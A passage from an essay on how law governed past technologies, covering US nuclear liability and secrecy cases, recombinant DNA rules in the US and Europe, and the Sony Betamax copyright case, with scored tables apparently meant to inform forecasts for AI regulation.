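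Congress has since changed who pays. Under a 1966 amendment, reactor owners can no longer defend themselves after a severe accident by arguing that they were not at fault. In 1975 Congress required every reactor owner to contribute up to $5 million after an accident at any plant in the country. By 1978, Chief Justice Warren Burger calculated, the owners of 63 reactors would have paid $315 million of the $560 million, insurers $140 million and the government $105 million. Each additional reactor reduced the government's share by $5 million, and by the early 1980s that share had fallen to zero for large reactors.

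In March 2024 Congress renewed the Act until the end of 2065. The same spending package raised the Energy Department's indemnity for accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion, according to E&E News' *Spending package would extend nuclear insurance backstop*. According to the Congressional Research Service, the owners of the 95 covered reactors would contribute at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the pool of more than $16 billion that now covers large reactors would take more than six years to pay out in full. For reactors under 100 megawatts, liability is still capped at the 1957 figure of $560 million, and the government pays whatever the required insurance doesn't cover.

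Claims have never reached the cap. The costliest American accident, Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which the insurers paid. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in the 1970s, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they did not spend, and the families returned several thousand dollars.

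The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. US law would cap liability for an accident on that scale at $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry does not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a guaranteed fund and may get their money sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. The subsidy is real, but its size depends on the probability of a very rare accident, which nobody can estimate well.

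### What the courts decided

In the 1970s an environmental group, a labour organisation and 40 people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas challenged the cap. A federal trial judge struck it down. He found that $560 million had no rational relation to the possible losses, that the cap encouraged carelessness and that victims got nothing in exchange for the rights they lost.

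The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Burger's opinion treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless it is arbitrary and irrational. He conceded that any ceiling would be arbitrary in the sense that nobody could calculate the right figure. But he accepted the cap because damage above it was extremely unlikely and Congress had promised to act if it happened. He considered a guaranteed fund that paid victims without proof of fault a fair substitute for suing a company that might run out of money. He also rejected the argument that the cap encouraged carelessness, because a serious accident could bankrupt the utility itself.

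To sue, the plaintiffs had to show that the Act harmed them, so they argued that nobody would build the plants without the cap. Much of their evidence was what company executives had told Congress in 1956 and 1957. The executives were bargaining for protection at the time and had reason to exaggerate, but the Court accepted the trial judge's finding that they were probably right. Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978) described the Court as jumping hurdles to uphold the Act. Three justices would have dismissed the suit without ruling on the cap.

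In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven method of permanently disposing of their most radioactive waste. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so a state ban based on safety would be invalid. But Congress had left the states their traditional power to decide whether a power plant was needed and worth its cost. California said its concern was economic, because reactors might have to shut down once their storage pools filled with used fuel. The Court accepted this and declined to look for a hidden motive. It reasoned that a state could stop nuclear plants anyway by refusing, on economic grounds, to certify each one.

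The Environmental Law Reporter (1983) noted that the decision surprised many observers. The United States still has no permanent repository for this waste, so a law that left safety to the federal government has had much the same effect as a ban.

In 1984 the Court decided whether federal control of nuclear safety blocked lawsuits under state law. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel. In November 1974 monitors found plutonium on her body on three successive days, and then in her apartment. She died in a car crash six days later. A jury awarded her estate $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Kerr-McGee argued that punishing it under state law amounted to state regulation of nuclear safety.

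The Court rejected that argument by five votes to four in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984). The majority reasoned that Congress had passed Price-Anderson because companies feared ruinous suits under state law, so it must have assumed that people could bring such suits. The majority admitted that this was in tension with exclusive federal control of safety, but concluded that Congress had been willing to tolerate it. The dissenters objected that Congress had kept the states out of nuclear safety because they lacked the expertise, and now an untrained jury could penalise a company for failing to meet the jury's own idea of safety. The parties later settled for $1.38 million.

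Nuclear law thus preempted state safety rules but not lawsuits under state law, as the 1966 car safety law also did. A federal law that preempts state regulation of AI could do the same, and companies would then still be open to jury trials in every state.

### Counting material and keeping secrets

Government control of nuclear energy was practical because every user needed a scarce material. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium can fuel a bomb, and concentrating that portion, or making plutonium in a reactor, required enormous plants. The United States spent roughly $2 billion on the wartime bomb project, more than four-fifths of it on the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the material. By owning those plants, the government could control the technology without watching every physicist in the country. Export controls on AI chips rest on a similar idea.

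Officials can guard fissile material and measure it, though with limited precision. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in Silkwood, Kerr-McGee could not account for 4.4 of the 842 kilograms of plutonium its plant received between 1972 and 1976, or 0.522 per cent, just over the 0.5 per cent that regulators allowed. Measurement errors may explain much of the gap, but the Nagasaki bomb contained only about six kilograms of plutonium. A plant could come close to meeting the accounting rule while losing track of most of a bomb's worth, so licensed plants need guards as well as material accounting.

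Secrets were much harder to keep. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime project, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, years before many American officials expected it. Even with the design, it needed four years, largely because it had to find uranium and build a reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium. Britain lost access to American data under the 1946 Act and tested its own bomb in 1952. So the bottleneck delayed but did not stop governments that could afford their own plants. The bottleneck was much more effective inside the United States, where no private group is publicly known to have built a bomb.

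In 1979 the US government tried to stop The Progressive, a Wisconsin monthly, from publishing an article on the basic design of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the design from unclassified sources and interviews. When Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, it kept the offence of disclosing Restricted Data and included a section on injunctions, which are court orders forbidding an act. In United States v. Progressive, Judge Robert Warren relied on the Act to block publication. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner.

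Warren had to explain why his case differed from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He reasoned that Morland's article contained technical details rather than historical documents, and that the Atomic Energy Act authorised an injunction, whereas no statute had done so in the earlier case.

The magazine appealed. Before the appeal court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur researcher with much the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and The Progressive published the article that November. One trial judge had held that the government could stop publication of weapons information, but no higher court has decided whether that is constitutional. The injunction was useless once the information appeared elsewhere. The fissile-material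 bottleneck still limited the damage, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb as its trigger, and a fission bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

### Why Congress was so strict

Nuclear energy's wartime origin is the simplest explanation for the state monopoly, but it did not make one necessary. It made a monopoly easy because the government already owned the plants in 1946, so Congress only had to keep them. Radar also came out of a large, secret wartime programme, but after the war its American developers published their technical work in 28 volumes, and private companies sold radar sets.

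The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave Congress a much stronger motive. Congress worried more about the bomb than about radiation itself. X-ray machines and radium had been injuring people for decades, and Walker and Wellock mention tragic results from frivolous uses of both. Yet the federal government left them largely to the states, and federal licensing did not cover radium until 2005. Radium was also scarce and easy to count, so a physical bottleneck alone did not lead to strict control either.

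However, visible destruction cannot explain why Congress let private firms into nuclear energy in 1954. By then both superpowers had tested bombs far more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima.

The lack of existing users helps explain the monopoly. In 1946 no utility owned a reactor and no customer depended on one, so the monopoly took nothing away from anybody, whereas steamboat owners in 1838 had boats to protect. Once firms became interested in nuclear power, they asked for technical data and got it in 1954, then asked for protection from lawsuits and got it in 1957. They had a strong bargaining position because Congress wanted reactors more than they did. A utility could always build a coal plant, but Congress feared losing a race with the Soviet Union. That difference seems to best explain the liability cap.

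The small number of nuclear producers made licensing manageable, but it does not seem to be a reason to require licences. Only 14 reactors were running or under construction in 1962, so officials could study each one. The car industry also had few producers, yet its new models need no licence.

Blame explains the legal settlements over steamboats and cars well, but it explains little about the American state monopoly on atomic energy created in 1946. The atomic bomb deaths were deliberate, and the government that took control of the technology had caused them. American politics doesn't explain much either, because Britain also put atomic energy under state control in 1946, and when it licensed private reactors in 1959 it capped their owners' liability at £5 million.

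Congress probably imposed the monopoly because it feared the bomb, was able to do so because of the bottleneck, and met little objection because the technology had no users yet. All three factors were present in 1946, so this case alone cannot show how much each mattered. The later changes are more informative. Rules on ownership and liability loosened when private firms and foreign rivals appeared, but anyone holding a significant quantity of fissile material still needs a licence.

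### Whether licensing held nuclear power back

Critics argue that licensing held back civilian nuclear power because utilities waited years for approval and had to alter half-built plants as the rules changed, while interest on their loans piled up. Congress has taken the complaint seriously. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce, in *Atomic Energy Advancement Act* (2024), recommended a bill for "efficient, timely, and predictable licensing", and a law passed in July 2024 called for more efficient licensing.

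The main reply is that cost was a problem from the start. In 1955 AEC commissioner Willard Libby warned that "unnecessary regulation" could stop the industry from developing, and the AEC tried to write rules that would not burden it. Utilities still hesitated because nuclear electricity cost more than electricity from coal. Orders for new reactors collapsed in the mid-1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive, several years before the Three Mile Island accident led to much stricter rules. Licensing probably added a lot to the cost of plants under construction around 1979. But the United States has licensed more than 100 power reactors, so it is hard to blame the licence itself for the industry's decline.

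### The scores

| Technology and date | Control in advance | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear energy, 1946 | 4: state monopoly | 1: government liable, with a large exception |
| US nuclear energy, 1954 | 3: licence for each reactor | 2: ordinary state law, no cap |
| US nuclear energy, 1957 | 3: licence for each reactor, with public hearings | 1: capped at $560 million |

The control scores are fairly clear, but the liability scores for 1946 and 1954 are not. In 1946 the likely defendant was the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which became law the day after the Atomic Energy Act, let people sue the government for negligence but not over policy decisions. Courts later used that exception to reject claims from people living downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests, so 1 is the closest fit. In 1954 a state court might have held a reactor owner strictly liable, as it would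 a demolition firm, which would make the score 3. But no court had yet done so, and a victim could count only on ordinary negligence.

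## Recombinant DNA: rules made by scientists, and a split between America and Europe

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, although the technique had not hurt anyone. Their request led to safety rules that the US government attached to research grants. Congress considered making those rules law but never did, and when companies began to sell genetically modified products, the government regulated them under existing laws. The European Community passed new laws for the technology in 1990, and from 1998 its member states approved no new modified crops for more than five years.

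### The moratorium and Asilomar

The technique relies on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at a particular sequence. Some of them leave "sticky" ends, so two pieces cut by the same enzyme can join even if they came from different organisms. A biologist can join a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the gene whenever it divides.

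In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed putting the virus's DNA into Escherichia coli. E. coli was the bacterium usually used in such work, and some strains live in the human gut. By 1973 other researchers could splice almost any DNA. Scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the Academy turned to Berg.

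In the July 1974 letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists not to give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and not to link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed this moratorium.

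About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to end the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. They had almost no data on the hazards, and they had stopped the experiments that could have supplied it. They decided to match the precautions for each experiment to a guess about its danger. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed laboratories, and others were biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

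On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists, and one lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The organising committee wrote a statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it the next day. Two of them, James Watson and Stanley Cohen, had signed the 1974 letter. So the scientists probably acted partly from fear of microbes and partly from fear of outside regulation.

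### Rules attached to grants

The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving (P4), and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

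Fredrickson, who had become NIH director in 1975, issued the guidelines. He preferred guidelines to regulations because NIH could revise them quickly, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Researchers had to comply because NIH could cut off funding for the offending project or for every recombinant DNA project at the same institution. Other federal agencies applied the guidelines to their own grants.

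The guidelines did not bind private firms that took no NIH money. When Fredrickson met industry representatives in June 1976, they hesitated to promise compliance because they worried about trade secrets. Yet Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that most companies decided to comply. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, a 1981 study for Congress, gives two reasons. Firms wanted to avoid a statute, and they knew that a court hearing a negligence claim would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care.

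According to the National Library of Medicine's account, federal agencies compelled private laboratories to comply, but the Office of Technology Assessment found at the time that nobody could penalise a firm that ignored the NIH guidelines. Patricia King, a lawyer on the NIH committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the committee was approving industrial projects it had no power over. Even in universities, the record of compliance is unclear. By 1981 NIH knew of three violations, none of them dangerous, but a science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 found that among young researchers it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

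Vermeer suggests that similar governance might suit AI that is widely accessible but risky. One weakness in the comparison is that NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research, which gave it leverage that no government agency has over the companies that build frontier AI.

### Cambridge holds hearings

On the evening that NIH released the guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a city hearing on research at Harvard and MIT. Time's *Doomsday* quotes his warning that "Something could crawl out of the laboratory". The council imposed a three-month moratorium, later extended it by four months, and asked a board of eight citizens to study the question.

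*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the board met twice a week through the autumn to question scientists and hear them debate safety rules. In February 1977 the council accepted the board's advice and passed an ordinance that allowed the research under the NIH guidelines and also required a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. The ordinance covered everyone in the city, so a private laboratory in Cambridge had legal duties that one in the next town did not.

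Other towns, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and Berkeley, set their own rules. The New York legislature passed a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in 1977 after biologists lobbied hard against it, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

Harvard scientists resented the moratorium, and some said it had kept them from making a discovery that a California group made in the spring of 1977. But Cambridge soon became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Issues in Science and Technology partly credits the public hearings with building trust. Harvard and MIT would have attracted the industry anyway, so the safer conclusion is that modest, predictable rules did not drive it away.

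### Why the federal bills failed

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979. The most ambitious, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have set up a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Fields, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, reports that six of the commission's eleven members would have been non-biologists. Kennedy's bill and the main House bill, sponsored by Representative Paul Rogers, both cleared committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

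The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the loss of momentum largely to new evidence and lobbying. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had been among the more cautious scientists at Asilomar, tested the standard laboratory strain of E. coli and told NIH that using it posed no danger to people. In June 1977, infectious disease experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the alleged hazards were unsubstantiated. Other experiments suggested that bacteria and higher organisms exchange genes in nature, which made the technique look less novel. Scientists sent these findings to Congress, sometimes in draft, while arguing against the stricter bills. By October, even Berg thought legislation was unnecessary.

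In early 1977, however, many university researchers had wanted a federal law to replace the growing patchwork of local rules. *Red Tape and DNA*, a 1978 Harvard Crimson article by Chira, describes how Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA and hired a lobbyist to secure strong preemption of local rules. When an amendment weakened the preemption clause in the House bill, Harvard withdrew its support. Kennedy wanted towns like Cambridge to keep the right to set stricter rules. The dispute took up time while the evidence of danger weakened.

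Research on recombinant DNA gave Congress a reason not to act, whereas Congress had used research into the cause of steamboat explosions to decide what to require. There was also no accident to push Congress to legislate, and one infected laboratory worker in 1977 could plausibly have been enough to pass some version of the House bill.

Congress can restrict a technology without an accident, though. In December 2015 it used a budget provision to block treatments involving heritable changes to human DNA, which *Germ-Line Editing and Congressional Reaction* (2017) attributes to ethical worries. The 1977 recombinant DNA bills rested mainly on a physical danger, so the case for them became much weaker when that danger began to look small.

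Critics objected that the people judging the risk wanted to do the research. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, complained in 1978 that NIH was weakening its rules "without any scientific criteria whatsoever". NIH steadily relaxed the guidelines, and by November 1980 about 97 per cent of permitted experiments needed no federal registration or review. The scientists did have a conflict of interest, but three decades of research produced no new epidemic microbe, which supports their judgment.

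### Patents, a lawsuit and the Coordinated Framework

In Diamond v. Chakrabarty (1980), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a living organism made by a person could be patented as a "manufacture" or "composition of matter" under the patent statute. Ananda Chakrabarty, a scientist at General Electric, had used an older method than DNA splicing to put several plasmids into one bacterium so that it could break down crude oil. Opponents had warned of pollution, disease and a loss of respect for human life. Chief Justice Burger, who had written the Duke Power opinion two years earlier, replied that denying patents would not stop the research and that Congress should weigh such dangers.

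Congress did not act on the invitation. Later that year the biotechnology company Genentech sold shares to the public, and their price doubled on the first day. From then on, investors as well as professors would have opposed a restrictive law.

The next dispute was about releasing modified organisms outdoors. In 1983 NIH approved a University of California experiment with bacteria that normally help frost form on leaves. The researchers had removed the gene responsible and planned to spray the bacteria on potato plants. The activist Jeremy Rifkin's organisation sued, and in Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler (1985) a federal appeals court agreed that NIH had not properly considered whether the bacteria might spread. The court kept the experiment on hold until NIH did a better environmental review, but lifted a lower court's order against other releases. A 1969 statute on federal agencies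 required the review, so the requirement would not have covered a company acting without federal approval or money. The tests took place in 1987.

By then the White House had published its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, in June 1986. The framework was based on the view that existing laws were enough and that regulators should look at the product rather than the technique used to make it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture possible plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and some microbes.

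Maize that makes its own insecticide needs the Environmental Protection Agency's approval because the law already required approval for insecticides. In 1992 the FDA decided that most modified foods were no riskier than ordinary ones, and it has only asked companies to consult it before selling them. The United States never fully followed the principle of regulating the product rather than the technique. For many years the Department of Agriculture claimed authority over most modified crops because their developers had used DNA from a plant pest.

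### Europe writes a separate law

At first, American and western European rules hardly differed. A 1979 survey reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment lists most western European countries as having guidelines, many of them adapted from the American or British ones. Most of those countries enforced them through research funding. Britain was stricter than the United States in one respect, because from August 1978 it required researchers to notify a national advisory group.

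In April 1990 the European Community adopted two directives, one on work with modified microbes in closed facilities and one on releasing modified organisms into the environment. Under the release directive, a company needed approval for each product, whatever the product did. The company submitted an assessment of the risks to one national government, and the other governments could object. If any did, the decision went to a vote of the member states and then to the European Commission. Any government could also provisionally ban an approved product on its own territory if it had reason to think the product was dangerous.

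The Commission approved a modified soybean in 1996. In January 1997 it approved an insect-resistant maize over the objections of most member governments, and Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks. Approvals stopped after October 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the Community had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. No law imposed a moratorium, and officials denied that there was one. The new rules took effect over the next few years, and the Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for import in May 2004.

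The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 its panel found that there had been a general moratorium and that it had caused "undue delay", which trade rules forbid. The panel also found that bans in six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether modified foods were safe, and it did not rule against the European approval system itself.

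The ruling changed little on European farms, where the only modified crop grown commercially is one type of maize, mostly in Spain. In 2015 the European Union (EU) let governments ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and seventeen did so for all or nearly all of their territory. Yet Europe imports large amounts of modified soya to feed animals. In December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to free many gene-edited plants from most of these rules.

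### Why the two sides split

The best-known explanation is that food scares destroyed Europeans' trust in regulators. In March 1996, after years of assurances that British beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". The first shipments of modified soybeans arrived that autumn. The timing fits the halt in approvals, but a scare in 1996 cannot explain a law passed in 1990. The scare also began in Britain, yet the British government was not one of the five that promised to block approvals. British supermarkets did drop modified ingredients after customers turned against them.

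Organised opposition was also stronger in Europe. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against modified food, and by the end of 1999 Green parties sat in the governments of Germany, France and Italy. The United States had activists too, but its farmers were already using the seeds, and by 2000 more than half of American soybean acreage was genetically modified. That autumn, a modified maize approved only for animal feed was found in taco shells. The food companies recalled the products, and farmers later won a settlement of about $110 million, but Congress did not tighten the law. European farmers had planted almost no modified crops when the halt began, so they lost little from it. The nuclear monopoly of 1946 had likewise displaced no existing industry.

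The form of the law also mattered. The 1990 directive required politicians to decide on every modified crop, which gave opponents a decision to block. American opponents usually had to persuade a court that an agency had broken an existing statute, as Rifkin did. This difference explains how European opponents won, but not why there were so many of them. A separate approval process also doesn't always lead to refusal. Europe kept approving drugs made with modified organisms, such as human insulin, because patients could see the benefit, while soybeans that tolerated weedkiller offered shoppers no obvious benefit.

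In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel places the split in a wider pattern. He argues that American health and environmental rules were generally stricter than European ones until about 1990, and that the positions then reversed. He attributes the reversal to public pressure, the preferences of those in office, and the standards officials used to judge uncertain risks. European officials became more willing to restrict a product without firm evidence of harm, while American officials, under pressure from Republicans in Congress, increasingly demanded such evidence.

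In *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), Jonathan Wiener and colleagues compared a random sample of 100 risks and found only a slight overall shift towards greater European strictness. Vogel's account may therefore exaggerate the general reversal, but it fits modified crops well. The most plausible explanation is that the 1990 directive created the veto, and the scares and campaigns of the late 1990s gave governments a reason to use it.

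A technology's properties alone therefore cannot determine its legal settlement. The genes and seeds were the same, and often the companies were too, but the United States sold modified food with little special control while Europe stopped approving it. Any forecast for AI must also consider the jurisdiction, and the EU has again chosen to regulate a technology as such, this time through its AI Act. The technology did narrow the range of outcomes, though, since both sides ended up with fairly light rules for laboratory work and accepted medicines made with recombinant DNA.

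### The scores

The American product score averages quite different rules, since an insecticidal crop needs a licence and most modified foods need none. A score for crops alone could reasonably be 3. The European liability scores are uncertain because each country kept its own liability law. Germany's 1990 statute would score 3, since it made operators strictly liable, up to a cap, and presumed that the genetic modification had caused the harm.

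| Technology and date | Control in advance | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|
| US research with NIH money, 1976 | 2: mandatory safety standards | 2: ordinary negligence |
| US private research, 1976 | 0: voluntary compliance | 2: ordinary negligence |
| US modified crops and foods, 1986 | 2: licences for some, little for others | 2: negligence and product liability |
| European modified crops and foods, 1990 | 3: approval for each product | 2: mostly ordinary national law |
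| New European modified crops, 1998–2004 | 4: a ban in practice | 2: mostly ordinary national law |
| European modified crops and foods since 2004 | 3: approval for each product | 2: mostly ordinary national law |

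## The home video recorder: makers not liable for what users copy

The dispute over the home video recorder was about money that film studios might lose when viewers copied television programmes, not about danger to life. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the manufacturer owed the studios nothing. Congress considered a levy on recorders and blank tapes but never passed one. In March 2026 the Court's ruling in a similar case about an internet provider gave companies even more protection when their customers break copyright law.

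### The suit against Sony

Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975. The next year, within weeks of Congress passing the Copyright Act of 1976, Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued in Los Angeles. *Campbell at 21/Sony at 31* (Litman, 2015) describes this as the first suit that sought to hold a manufacturer responsible for copying by millions of people at home. Litman thinks members of Congress assumed that personal copies were legal and never imagined such a suit, although Congress had spent about twenty years on the revision.

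A Supreme Court law clerk took a harsher view in a 1983 memo, quoted in *The O'Connor Papers*, a post on the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade association's blog. Sony had been selling video recorders for commercial use since 1965, and the clerk thought Congress had deliberately left the problem to the courts. Either way, the new statute did not answer the question.

The studios sued one Betamax owner, William Griffiths, a client of their own law firm, but asked for nothing from him. He owned about 100 tapes and had planned to build a library, but found it too expensive and started taping over old programmes. The studios wanted Sony to pay damages and a share of the profits. They also wanted an injunction that would have stopped sales of the Betamax or forced Sony to redesign it so that it could not record copyrighted broadcasts.

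To win, the studios had to prove that taping programmes at home infringed copyright and that Sony was responsible for the infringement.

### What people did with their recorders

The Supreme Court's *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984) reports the results of surveys that both sides conducted in 1978 of several hundred Betamax owners. Owners mainly used the machine for "time-shifting", which meant recording a programme, watching it once and then erasing it. In the studios' survey, 75.4 per cent of owners time-shifted for at least half of their recording. In Sony's, 96 per cent had recorded something they would otherwise have missed, and 82 per cent watched as much ordinary television as before or more. Eighty-three per cent of the owners in Sony's survey said the machine had not changed how often they went to the cinema.

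Other survey answers helped the studios. The average owner had between 25 and 32 tapes, and more than 40 per cent of respondents to Sony's survey planned to watch their tapes more than once. Both surveys found that owners avoided commercials at least a quarter of the time, which mattered because advertisers paid for the programmes.

The trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979. He held that taping free broadcasts at home was fair use, an exception that lets people copy without permission when the purpose and the effect on the market justify it. The studios' own experts had conceded that taping a show just to watch it later would do "not a great deal of harm". He added that even if home taping did infringe copyright, Sony was no more responsible than the maker of a typewriter or a camera.

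The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, reversed the trial judge in 1981 but left his findings of fact in place. It reasoned that a viewer who copies a whole programme just to watch it creates nothing new, so the copying cannot be fair use and the studios did not have to prove harm. It held Sony liable because people bought the machine mainly to record television, and nearly all television was copyrighted. The court told the trial judge to reconsider an injunction, but suggested that a continuing royalty might work instead.

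### A rule borrowed from patent law

The Copyright Act did not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the majority opinion, borrowed a rule from patent law. Under that rule, a seller is liable for knowingly selling a part made especially for infringing a patent, but not for selling an ordinary article with substantial lawful uses. Without that limit, a patent holder could control the sale of goods that the patent does not cover.

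In copyright law, the rule allows a company to sell copying equipment that is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The word "capable" makes the test generous. Sony did not have to show that most taping was lawful, and the Supreme Court declined to say how much lawful use would be enough.

The Betamax passed the test partly because many copyright owners did not mind home taping. Representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they had no objection, and sport made up 7.3 per cent of Betamax use. Universal and Disney together accounted for well below 10 per cent of television programming, so if they had won, they could have interfered with a machine that other broadcasters were happy for viewers to use.

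Stevens also held that time-shifting was fair use even when the copyright owner objected. Viewers did it privately and not for profit, and the studios had already invited them to watch the programme for free. For noncommercial copying, he wrote, the copyright owner must show that some future harm is likely. The studios had admitted they had suffered no harm so far, and the trial judge found their predictions speculative.

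Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, would have made Sony bear the uncertainty about harm. He argued that harm from a new technology may be impossible to prove, so a reasonable possibility of it should be enough. European governments and American regulators later disagreed over modified crops on much the same question, which was who should lose when nobody yet knows how much harm a technology will do.

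Blackmun also argued that the recorder had created a new market. Buyers of recorders and tapes were evidently willing to pay to watch programmes at a convenient time, and all of that money was going to Sony. He would have sent the case back to find out how much of the actual taping infringed copyright, and held the manufacturer liable if virtually all of it did. He wrote that only "the most unimaginative manufacturer" could fail the majority's test.

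His best point was that a court could have ordered a royalty and let recorder sales continue. The majority worried that the studios would gain control over recorders, but that would follow only if a court banned their sale. The majority was right that the predictions of harm were weak, and the studios later made a great deal of money from films on tape. But that doesn't show that a small royalty would have done damage.

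### How close it was

The justices' private papers show that Sony nearly lost. The Court hears a case only if at least four justices vote to, and in 1982 only Warren Burger, Stevens, Blackmun and Sandra Day O'Connor voted to hear this one. According to the Disruptive Competition Project, O'Connor's clerk had advised that the Court might well turn the case down because Congress was already considering legislation. If O'Connor had voted against hearing it, the ruling against Sony would have stood.

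After the first argument in January 1983, a majority that included O'Connor appeared to favour the studios. Another clerk had told her in a memo that Sony's use of the patent rule was "bizarre", and she had written on it that home taping was not a productive use. Blackmun started drafting what he expected to be the majority opinion. O'Connor had difficulty with his draft and began working with Stevens, who was writing for the other side. The Court heard the case again in October, and she eventually gave Stevens his fifth vote.

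*The Betamax Case*, an undated student page at the University of Michigan, reproduces part of a memo that Stevens sent to Blackmun. Stevens wanted to protect privacy in the home and avoid imposing a large retroactive penalty on a company for a successful new product. He also thought the Court should hesitate before "branding literally millions of persons as lawbreakers". According to the page, Justice Lewis Powell voted for Sony in October and then switched to the dissent. The page also wrongly describes Stevens as a former attorney general, so the claim about Powell is less certain than the account of O'Connor.

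Twenty years after the ruling, a congressman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Betamax Legacy Plays On* credited the whole digital revolution in consumer electronics to the legal certainty it provided. But in early 1983, a forecaster with access to the justices' discussions would have predicted the opposite result. The machine, the surveys and the statute did not change between January 1983 and January 1984.

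If the Court had decided against Sony, a factor that now fits the liability scores of all seven cases would fit only six, and another factor might look better. The 1984 decision is therefore weak evidence about what causes lenient liability, and a forecast based on it should give a probability rather than a single answer.

The vote probably mattered more for who paid than for whether people could own a recorder. The Ninth Circuit and Blackmun both preferred to consider a royalty rather than a ban, and a ban on a machine that millions of families used would have been very hard to enforce. If Sony had lost, recorders would most likely have stayed on sale at a slightly higher price. It was therefore fairly predictable that recorders would not be controlled in advance, but the ruling on liability could almost as easily have gone the other way.

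### The levy that Congress did not pass

Within days of the Ninth Circuit's ruling in October 1981, members of Congress introduced bills to legalise home taping. Senator Charles Mathias and Representative Don Edwards wanted to combine legalisation with a levy on recorders and blank tapes, to be paid to copyright owners. Jack Valenti, the film studios' chief lobbyist, told a House panel in 1982 that the video recorder was as dangerous to film producers as the Boston Strangler was to a woman alone at home.

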